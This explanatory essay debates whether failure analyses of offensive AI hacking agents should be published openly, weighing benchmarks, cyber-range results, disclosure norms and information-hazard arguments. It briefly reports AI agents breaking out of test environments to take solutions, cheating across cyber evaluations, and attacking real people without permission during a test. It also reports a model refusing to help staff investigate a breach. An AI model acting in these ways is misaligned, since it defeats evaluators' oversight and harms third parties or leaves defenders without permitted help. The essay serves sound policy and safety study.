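# Should failure analyses of offensive AI agents be published openly?

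## What failure analyses of offensive AI agents are and how much they reveal

An offensive AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to tools so that it can carry out steps of a computer attack on its own. Security firms sell these agents for penetration testing, which is authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and attackers have begun to use them too. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes have tested the agents since 2023. They usually publish how often an agent succeeded, and some also publish a failure analysis, which examines where and why its attempts failed. Specialists disagree about how much of a failure analysis to publish, because an explanation that corrects an inflated claim or helps defenders decide what to protect first can also help attackers fix their agents.

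### Agents, tests and transcripts

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a scaffold. The model generates the commands to try. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, passes its commands to the target computer and returns the results. Scaffolds are mostly predictable programs, but models are unpredictable and may fail at a task once and succeed later with nothing changed. Users can also replace the model in a finished agent with a newer one without the builder's help. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how penetration testing works, whereas the author of a conventional attack program writes code against one particular target.

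Evaluators test agents in settings that differ in how closely they resemble a real attack. The simplest is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a larger setting, an isolated simulated network used for attack practice or testing. There the agent must plan an attack, chain many steps and recover when one fails, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

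Some agents are run on live networks, where the targets are real. An organisation may agree to let an agent attack its own systems, or evaluators may give an agent open internet access during a test, which can go badly wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

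Every run leaves a transcript, a full log of the initial instructions, the model's reasoning as far as the model writes it down, the commands it issued and the results that came back. AISI generates thousands of transcripts. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says they are worth studying because an average pass rate, though useful, hides important differences.

A pass does not show whether the agent cheated. Happe and colleagues report that an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and took the solution from the infrastructure hosting the challenge instead of solving it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Failures can also mislead. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether the same model would complete more tasks with more engineering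 effort.

### Five levels of detail

A failure analysis can reveal a little or a lot. Suppose researchers build a practice network for an invented Danish bakery, hide a cake recipe on one of its computers, and let an agent look for the recipe ten times. They could then publish any of the following, each of which reveals more than the one before.

1. Scores. The agent found the recipe in two attempts out of ten.
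2. The stage where attempts stopped. In all eight failed attempts the agent reached the bakery's office computer, and in none did it reach the machine with the recipe.
3. Categories of cause. In six of the eight the agent misinterpreted something it had read; in the other two it ran out of time.
4. Transcripts and prompts. The researchers release their instructions to the agent and the complete logs, where a reader can follow the agent as it opens a list of folders with Danish names, treats the names as damaged text and turns back.
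5. Changes that repaired the failure. The researchers add a Danish dictionary to the scaffold, repeat the test and report eight successes out of ten.

A score of two out of ten shouldn't reassure the bakery, because the obstacle was an accident of language that had nothing to do with its security. Neither the score nor the stage at which the agent got stuck reveals this. The categories begin to show the cause, and the transcripts make it plain. Someone who owns another agent with the same fault learns almost nothing from the score and roughly where to look from the categories, but can use the dictionary as a finished fix, with evidence that it helps.

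The steps are also uneven in size. A patient reader of the transcripts could have thought of the dictionary, so the difference between the last two levels is mostly labour. That labour is shrinking. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool for following an agent's work through its transcripts, and the American standards agency NIST has worked with AISI and other evaluators on a guide to building transcript-review tools. The tools are meant to make evaluations more trustworthy, and their results still need checking against human judgement, but they also help anyone with a published log diagnose an agent's failures faster.

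Documents about real agents sit at different points on this scale. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws, as 100%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, breaks the scores down by type of skill and adds that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports where an agent stopped. Kimi K3, which its developer Moonshot has published for others to run, never got as far as running code of its own choosing on 41 tasks involving V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. Academic failure studies of penetration-testing agents examine the causes of failure, and companies and institutes sometimes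 remove parts of their own failure studies before publication.

### Who writes failure analyses

Academics mostly say they want to prepare defenders. Happe and colleagues found that researchers who build penetration-testing agents often add a second justification, that their prototypes are still too weak for anyone to misuse. That was a fair point in 2023 but is much less convincing now, so researchers increasingly have to rely on the benefit to defenders alone.

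AI companies have a more immediate use for the diagnosis. OpenAI rates its models by how dangerous their abilities are and reserves its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", for a model that can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A model that fails a test of these abilities may lack them, or it may have had too little time or a poor scaffold. The company needs to know which before it settles on safeguards.

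Government institutes, working from outside the company, face the same doubt. In the abstract for *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a talk on AISI's methods, Ududec gives two reasons for mining transcripts: to detect task faults that could lead evaluators to misjudge a model, and to understand how agents' capabilities are evolving. NIST raises the first concern when it warns that cheating on agent benchmarks may become a larger threat as models improve.

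Investigators of real attacks have less evidence, since they usually see what the agent did to the victim but not its reasoning. They aim to tell organisations what to fix. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. In AISI's July incident, unusually, the investigators also had the logs, and in October the institute published an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did.

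### Dual-use and uplift

Offensive agents are clearly dual-use, meaning that they are useful for both protection and harm. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for faults in a copy of its own research platform, and fixed the ones they found, including a misconfiguration that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The attackers in the NCSC's account did something similar to other people's systems, using software designed for authorised testing. Because the two uses are so similar, restrictions on the agents can also block defenders. After an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to use an Anthropic model to investigate the break-in. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so they used an open-weight one instead.

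Uplift is the ability that a piece of information or a tool gives its user beyond what they could have done anyway. That comparison is central to arguments about publication. The NCSC judged that the tools in the recent attacks gave the typical attacker no new capability, but it also said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper, larger in scale and more persistent. This second kind of uplift is easy to overlook if one asks only whether an attacker can now do something previously impossible.

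The dispute over a failure analysis is about how much reading it improves the agent an attacker would otherwise have built. The improvement is small if the cause of the failure was obvious or if the next model removes it. It would be large if the cause took a lot of work to find and the fix lasted. Happe and colleagues propose withholding a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence, and this rule could also apply to analyses. They acknowledge that it contradicts the hacker community's ethos of full disclosure, under which people immediately publish a vulnerability's details to everyone.

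### Capability in December 2026

How long a weakness lasts depends on how fast agents improve, and they have improved very fast. Happe and colleagues describe the progress since 2023, when models such as GPT-3.5 showed little skill at hacking. During 2024 it became easy to connect models to tools, and in 2025 models that reason at length before acting brought some research prototypes level with junior penetration testers. A stronger generation of models arrived around November 2025, and one existing prototype reportedly improved 16- to 25-fold with them. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In April 2026 the same model became the first to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

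On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had planted a weak route for agents to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy because it wanted to know whether models could discover an attack path by themselves (AISI, 2026, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*).

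AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

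Several conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the models in public use. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence about finding a way through a hardened network, weaker evidence about getting in from outside, and no evidence about escaping an alert defender. Thesis9 notes that AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress of this kind changes every organisation's risk calculation.

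A failure analysis can go out of date quickly. An analysis written in August of why GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through Zero Energy would have described obstacles that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, overcame every time. An analysis of a 2025 agent is older still, and may describe weaknesses that no longer exist. Even the limit that Irregular reported for GPT-6 Astra, no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, is in tension with AISI's result for the same model, although the two do not strictly conflict because the tests used different targets and AISI's gave the model that accidental head start. A reader who had taken Irregular's limit as a settled fact about the model would have planned badly.

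An outdated diagnosis is of little use to attackers or defenders. Some weaknesses also disappear faster than others. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 85% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but by only 52% to 51% at evasion. Not all attackers use the newest model. The NCSC listed "cheap, capable open models" among the causes of the recent rise in attacks, and AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A diagnosis that is out of date for the best agents may therefore stay accurate for some months longer for those that anyone can download.

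### Three positions

Supporters of full publication want researchers to release everything, including transcripts and repairs, because defenders, policymakers and other scientists cannot check or act on a finding without seeing its details. Those who would withhold the details would publish only scores and perhaps a general account of where attempts stopped, because they think any further diagnosis helps attackers more than anyone else. Supporters of tiered release would publish a summary for everyone and either reserve the sensitive details for vetted readers or hold them back until a later date.

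## The case for publishing in full

Researchers who favour full publication have mostly defended it in their papers' ethics statements, where they explain why they released an agent or a benchmark. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since extended) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce offensive agents. Researchers released their code in 39% of the papers and printed attack prompts without the full code in another 11%. They said they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons in only 7%, and did not mention the matter in 43%. These decisions concern agents more often than failure analyses, but the same reasoning applies to both, because anyone with a working agent can run it and read the transcripts.

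*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) sets out the reasoning most fully. It introduces a benchmark of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, which the team published along with the data and its own agent. The paper acknowledges that other researchers had withheld the details of similar work and that release might bring stronger agents sooner, but it gives four reasons for publishing anyway. It argues that open-source attack tools such as Metasploit have long done more good than harm, and that other teams had already released comparable agents, so "any marginal increase in risk would be minimal". It also argues that governments were preparing to regulate AI with little systematic evidence, and that nobody can reproduce a result without the code and data. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) adopts this reasoning for a benchmark built on 40 real vulnerabilities that had earned their finders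 a reward, and adds that its tasks also test agents at repairing software, which favours defenders.

The Cybench statement also reassured readers that agents failed at difficult tasks, though this is now out of date. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the benchmark's tasks unaided, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

### Capable attackers can run the agents themselves

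An attacker who already has an agent does not need anyone else's transcripts, since every attempt produces one. The attacker's own transcripts also show how the agent failed against the intended target, whereas a published analysis describes how somebody else's agent failed on a practice network. On this view, secrecy makes a capable attacker spend some time reading their own transcripts and keeps the knowledge from everyone else. *Cybench* cites a related point from the security literature, that restrictions bind law-abiding people while criminals get equivalent tools on the black market.

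In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for publishing in full. They compared three agents of their own design with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 30 web-hacking challenges. Their designs, using OpenAI's GPT-5, each solved at most 19. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19, and it failed at the same kinds of challenge as their most elaborate design. It cost $1.26 per challenge on average, so anyone could have spent less than $40 to find out where these agents got stuck.

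Finding out why an agent failed is harder. The Turin team solved all 30 challenges by hand so that it could tell at which step an agent had gone wrong, and an attacker who can do that has little need for the agent. A published diagnosis spares less skilled attackers this work. The marginal-risk argument also gets weaker each time it is used, because each team compares its release with everything already public. Cybench cited earlier releases, and BountyBench cited Cybench and others. Each team was probably right that its own release added little risk, but nobody had to justify the combined risk.

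Supporters of publication can reply that less skilled attackers gain more by waiting for the next model. The Turin team's simplest agent solved 9 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, and its more elaborate designs did not improve on the best result. This is a good answer to worries about scaffolds in general, but it does not settle whether failure analyses should be published, because the team did not build those designs to fix the faults it diagnosed.

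The argument is therefore strong for publishing scores and the stage where attempts stopped, because anyone with an agent and forty dollars can learn these. For categories of cause and transcripts, it applies only to attackers who could diagnose the failures themselves. It does not support publishing repairs, since running an agent does not reveal which change would fix it.

### Nobody can check a result they cannot inspect

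In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies ask the public "to trust benchmark results without evidence". They read transcripts from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated customers, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Once they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model could be expected to complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An error of that size in a test of offensive agents would make them look about half as reliable as they are, and readers could not detect it from the published score.

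In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions propose that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also release the data behind it in a common format: the content of each task, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. An agent's response is its whole run, so the proposal would mean publishing transcripts.

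To show that this is feasible, the researchers assembled 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One benchmark is meant to test simple deduction, with questions such as what a wolf called Emily is afraid of. They grouped its questions by which models answered them correctly, and found that the groups corresponded to the answers. One group contained only questions whose answer was "sheep", and another almost only questions whose answer was "wolf". Part of the score apparently reflected which animal a model tended to name, and an average could not have shown this.

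The obvious objection is that developers may train their models on the published tasks, deliberately or not, so that later scores mean little. The Johns Hopkins group replies that publication also helps developers filter the tasks out of their training data and helps outsiders check whether they did. But filtering depends on developers wanting to do it. The group accordingly allows three exceptions: benchmark makers may hold back some tasks for periodic retesting, limit access to registered researchers who accept terms of use, or release the data after a fixed delay. It admits that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. Its reasons for restricting data are privacy, licensing and the integrity of the benchmark, not misuse by attackers, so the proposal needs an extra argument before it can cover offensive agents.

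### A second look at near-human claims

The Turin study shows what inspection can add in offensive security. In 2025 Anthropic and XBOW, a company that sells a penetration-testing agent, reported results close to those of human experts. Bouchari and colleagues tested such claims on 30 challenges from XBOW's own benchmark, covering 14 types of vulnerability. XBOW does not publish the solutions, so models are less likely to have learned them in training. The team ran each of its own designs three times on every challenge, with a limit of 50 steps, and ran Claude Code once.

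The Turin team confirmed that a general-purpose agent can match specially built ones and that the choice of model matters a great deal. It did not confirm near-human skill. Its score was 19 out of 30, or 63%, while XBOW, according to Happe and colleagues, has reported up to 84.62% on its own benchmarks. The comparison is loose, because the agents and the selection of challenges differ. The team could not resolve the discrepancy because the earlier work did not include the material needed to reproduce it. The old claims may have been inflated, or the closed systems may have been better, and outsiders cannot tell which.

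The team could say much more about its own agents. Its best design identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges and solved 19, so four failures came after a correct start. According to the logs, the agent in one failed run found a way past the target's filter, abandoned it, and spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. A score counts that run the same as one in which the agent made no progress.

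Bouchari and colleagues concluded that the shared ceiling of 19 suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. The evidence for this was weak, since they traced some of the failures to tools the agents lacked, and newer models have weakened it further. Because the team published its agents and transcripts, anyone can rerun the same test with a newer model and see which failures remain. The team shares its solutions only on request, in line with XBOW's policy, but the log of a successful run probably contains much of the solution.

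Full publication lets people check a result without first being approved as reviewers. Critics may prefer to show the logs only to a few trustworthy reviewers, who could verify the result without exposing the logs to attackers. Kirgis and colleagues themselves recommend redaction, and access to transcripts for independent evaluators, to address worries about contamination, trade secrets and privacy. But somebody then has to choose the reviewers. Two of the Turin study's six authors work for Huawei's French subsidiary, and an American company might well have turned them down. They needed nobody's permission because XBOW had published its challenges.

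Even researchers committed to publishing withhold transcripts that contain working attacks on software people use. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 13 real Android apps and found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Zhang was also first author of the Cybench and BountyBench papers, and the team cites both as precedents for releasing its benchmark, but it withheld the agents' exploits and run logs. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) made a similar choice while waiting for software makers to act on the flaws it had reported, and acknowledged that this limits independent reruns.

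This argument makes the strongest case of the four for releasing transcripts and prompts, at least for tests on practice targets. It supports publishing repairs only when a team claims a repair raised its score, because others cannot check that claim without knowing what the team changed.

### Secrecy leaves the knowledge with a few

AI companies and government institutes can run the strongest models with safeguards switched off, so they see failures that nobody else can. If they don't publish their explanations, everyone else must take their word for what an agent cannot do. Happe and colleagues point out that the field is already concentrated. By their reading of the May 2026 rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, American companies accounted for over 52% and Chinese companies for more than 35%. They worry that gatekeepers will restrict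 access unfairly, and note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use its Mythos model.

Open research has also informed AI developers and governments. *Cybench* argued that governments often lack systematic information about what these agents can do, and that public evidence would help them regulate responsibly. A year later, *BountyBench* reported that Anthropic and the government AI safety institutes had drawn on *Cybench* in their own assessments.

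It is less clear that publishing the details would spread power more evenly. A small country's ministry that reads why an agent failed gains some understanding, but a rival state's hacking unit may use the same details to improve its own agents. Happe and colleagues worry about gatekeepers, yet they recommend that companies keep models with offensive capabilities closed and verify who their customers are. A company can keep a model closed and still explain publicly where it fails. Happe and colleagues also want anyone who builds an offensive tool to name the exact models tested and publish a safety review that includes the actions the scaffold cannot prevent.

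Legislators and voters need to know what an agent cannot yet do and whether the obstacle is likely to last. Scores, the stage where attempts stopped, and broad categories of cause are enough for that. Concern about concentrated knowledge is therefore a good reason to publish the first three levels, but not prompts or repairs.

### Defenders are too many to reach privately

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product can warn its maker, but an offensive agent could attack almost anyone, so someone who learns how it behaves has nobody in particular to warn. Happe and colleagues consider private disclosure before release practically infeasible for such agents. Supporters of full disclosure in security have long preferred open publication as a way to make defenders act.

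The defenders who most need help are often the hardest to reach. In 39 of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito examined, the researchers justified their work by the shortage of penetration testers or the wish to make testing more widely available. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) acknowledges that it could serve malicious readers as a reference. It defends publication on the grounds that many small and medium-sized organisations cannot afford enough security testing while attackers keep improving, and says that "avoiding the discussion is not the answer". In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that their agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with human professionals on a live network at a fraction of the cost, and they released it to widen defenders' access to such tools. In *Incalmo*, Singer and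 colleagues (2025) expect their attack agent to help defenders find gaps in their networks before attackers do, and argue that dual-use security tools often benefit defenders more than attackers.

But much of what these teams publish is of little direct use to a small organisation. Happe and Cito found that only 7% of the papers offered countermeasures specific to AI attackers, and another 24% gave generic advice on hardening systems. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), using autonomous agents successfully required oversight by highly skilled people, whom small organisations are least likely to employ. Using the agents now takes less skill, but that is true for attackers too.

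Supporters of openness have two partial replies. The first is that teams that released code or prompts reported some countermeasure against misuse more often (11 of 27 papers) than the rest did (7 of 27), even though withholding code for security reasons counted as a countermeasure. A difference that small could be chance. The second is that the same agents can be better at defence than at attack. In *BountyBench*, OpenAI's coding agent running o3 repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities but exploited only 47.5%, though the five agents the researchers built themselves were about equally good at both.

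A plain account of why agents fail, with advice on what to do about it, reaches many defenders at once, and most of them have no use for the transcripts. Some defenders run their own testing agents, though, and a repair that makes such an agent better at attack also makes it better at finding their weak points. This is the only one of the four arguments that gives an independent reason to publish repairs, but the same repair also works in an attacker's agent. Publishing it helps on balance only if defenders adopt it sooner, or use it more widely, than attackers do. *Cybench* expresses the hope that others will build on its code and speed up scientific progress, and it lists faster progress towards stronger agents among the possible harms.

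## The case for keeping the details unpublished

An attacker can learn from a detailed failure analysis why an agent keeps failing, and sometimes how to fix it. In the bakery example, a Danish dictionary alone raises the agent's success rate from two in ten attempts to eight, and the bakery can do little with that information. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a team that withholds the dictionary can still publish it later if the danger turns out to be small.

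The danger of publishing a failure analysis is hard to judge at the time. Happe and Cito point out that the potential harm of an offensive agent grows as models improve, even if its builders do no further work. Only two of the 54 papers they audited acknowledged that better models would make the researchers' own work easier to abuse. A diagnosis can instead become less dangerous, since the next model may not make the same mistake. That publication can't be undone therefore matters most for faults that persist in later models, and a team rarely knows when it publishes whether it has found one.

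### Information hazards

The vocabulary for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared reader can develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a fact that may already be public, which can raise the risk because attackers have countless avenues to try and need help choosing among them.

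Failure analyses can contain three kinds of information hazard. Prompts and repairs are data hazards because an attacker can copy them. A category of cause is closer to an idea hazard. Even the stage where attempts stopped can be an attention hazard, because it can show an attacker where to spend effort. Bostrom observes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Similarly, the better researchers get at concentrating on an agent's most serious faults, the more useful their findings become to an attacker. A survey that ranked such faults across many published papers could be hazardous even if none of the papers was.

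Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, and he thinks the best response to a hazard is often to proceed as if it did not exist. Many ordinary security publications carry some information hazard by his definition, so calling a failure analysis an information hazard is not enough to show that a team should withhold it.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for comparing how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so they treat its result as only one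 input to a decision.

Publication matters less if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They exclude the common argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This directly answers the marginal-risk reasoning in *Cybench*.

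Attackers could almost certainly learn an agent's scores and the stage where its attempts stopped without a published failure analysis. Causes are harder to find, and under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework the effect of publishing them depends on the whole population of attackers, not just the most capable. They argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", among people skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The typical attacker in the NCSC's account, who uses cheap open models and software built for authorised testing, seems to fit. Someone who is nearly an expert would benefit from knowing the category of cause, while a beginner would benefit from a finished repair.

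AI is moving both edges of this zone. Tools that read transcripts help less skilled people diagnose their own agents, so a published diagnosis is less useful to them. But coding assistants also let them make repairs they have only read about, which makes a published diagnosis more useful. The framework does not determine which effect is larger. The natural way to find out is to run experiments on whether a diagnosis improves an agent.

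The framework also covers how easily each side can use the knowledge. Happe and colleagues note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits who can misuse published research on pathogens, whereas an off-the-shelf language model costs very little to start using. An attacker may be able to repair an agent without any equipment. Most defenders would have to turn the same finding into changes to their own networks, and many have nobody to do it.

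Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, a property that Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. Their example is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Similarly, if an analysis showed that a certain obstacle stops agents, defenders could install more of it, but attackers could train their agents to get past it.

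Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and they can distribute it easily. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems, published in 2003, that let someone derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the system. Most defences suggested by a failure analysis fall between these cases. An organisation might change which weaknesses it fixes first, but thousands would have to do so separately, while an attacker need change only one scaffold.

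Defenders have gained far more from using strong agents than they are likely to gain from reading why weak ones fail. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, when it was using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws, up from a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

### Why software disclosure is an unreliable guide

Much of the argument for openness in AI comes from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find, at least after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe show how critics used this argument against OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2. Salesforce's chief scientist cited information security research when he released his team's language model in full. Two Brown University students rebuilt GPT-2 to show that delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait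 only about a month before publishing a flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these conclusions may not carry over to AI. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can patch a habit the way they patch code. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

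Their reason fits offensive agents only partly, since the agents mostly attack computers, which people can patch. But the analogy with software disclosure is also weak because a vulnerability report describes a fault in the defender's system, while a failure analysis describes a fault in the attacking tool, and the obvious repair improves the attack. Penetration testers benefit from that repair too, but businesses that don't employ them, such as a small bakery, do not.

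Some critics in the GPT-2 debate thought the model was harmless because its text was hard to steer, which made it a poor tool for disinformation. Other researchers had begun to remove that limitation by the time Shevlane and Dafoe published their paper, which therefore recommends judging research by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it. By that standard, the fact that an offensive agent is still too weak to misuse is a poor reason to publish a detailed account of why it is weak.

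### Testing a capability and bringing it out

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, in which even rivals gain by sharing. For example, a company that finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to warn others. But the paper adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share".

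Eliciting a capability means getting a model to show an ability that ordinary use or testing may not bring out. Repairing a failing agent often does this, whereas a score only records a test. Prompts are closer to elicitation than categories of cause, which are more like testing. The remark therefore supports withholding the two most detailed levels, though it does not mention failure analyses and its wording is only that such methods "could be" sensitive.

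*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published a year later, omits the reservation from the matching passage. It describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest that may become critical within months. Its contributors also want evaluation reports to document how testers elicited a model's abilities. A confidential report could do that, so the two editions do not strictly conflict, but the later one offers less support for secrecy.

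### Studying agents only in closed ranges

A failure analysis can be worth writing even if it is kept from the public. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders must build offensive agents themselves or learn about the attacks only after they succeed. It proposes confining these agents to audited cyber ranges that faithfully copy real systems, have no connection to the public internet, and keep tamper-evident logs of everything the agents do, including their failures.

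Developers would test every version of an agent and use its measured ability to decide where it could run. Defenders would then turn the findings into suggested patches, software tests and separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. These defensive agents could be released to everyone while the offensive ones stayed in the range.

This is the most constructive version of the case for withholding, because it answers the objection that secrecy leaves small organisations without help. Few of them could use a transcript, and most would rather have a tool that finds and repairs their weak points. The people who run the range would still read the failure analysis in full. Zhuo and colleagues have published a discussion of the general weaknesses of early-2026 agents, so they evidently do not think every account of failure must stay private.

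The plan depends on containment, which has already failed at both AISI and OpenAI. The separation between offensive and defensive agents is also untested. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers can cheaply undo a model's safety training by training it further on a small dataset. If so, attackers might also recover offensive skill from a defensive agent that learned from attack logs.

### Publications as training data

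A newer worry is that published details become training data for AI models. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, the company's global head of adversary simulation, recalls that using a published hacking technique once took skill. An inexperienced attacker had to read carefully, set up a test system and work through the errors, which gave defenders time to respond. Now developers train models on public blog posts, code and conference recordings, and an attacker with a reasonably good model can skip much of that work.

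Fussell thinks that the value of sharing among professionals usually outweighs the harm, but he is not sure this will remain true much longer. He expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only groups, and says that some conference speakers already describe techniques without releasing the full code. He admits that newcomers will then find it harder to learn the trade, and that security vendors that relied on public research to detect attacks will have to pay for private partnerships.

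Transcripts may be more useful for training than the blog posts Fussell describes. Zhuo and colleagues report that long records of offensive agents at work are scarce, and that researchers have improved agents by training them on artificial records. Publishing transcripts would add real examples, and publishing the researchers' repairs as well would pair mistakes with corrections.

Fussell offers no measurements, however, and the effect probably varies widely between developers. Leading AI companies can generate as many transcripts as they like, so a few hundred more from a university would hardly matter to them. They would matter more to someone adapting an open-weight model on a small budget. Developers could also filter such material out of their training data. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus consider this the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. Zhuo and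 colleagues doubt that filtering is enough, because models can work out attacks using general reasoning and programming skills. If they are right, withholding a few transcripts would not achieve much either.

### What secrecy costs

Zhuo and colleagues expect even closely guarded models to leak or to be matched by independent work. A fix for an agent's failure is much easier to leak than a model, since it may fit in a sentence. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to the secret. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that he calls rather dull. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Similarly, a team would create an idea hazard just by announcing that a simple, secret change had greatly improved its agent. Withholding works best when nobody mentions it, but then outsiders cannot object.

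Even if secrecy works, it may provide a delay of only months. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and reports a broad expectation that offensive abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread. The delay still helps if defenders use it to fix known weaknesses, but it helps little if they don't know that they should hurry.

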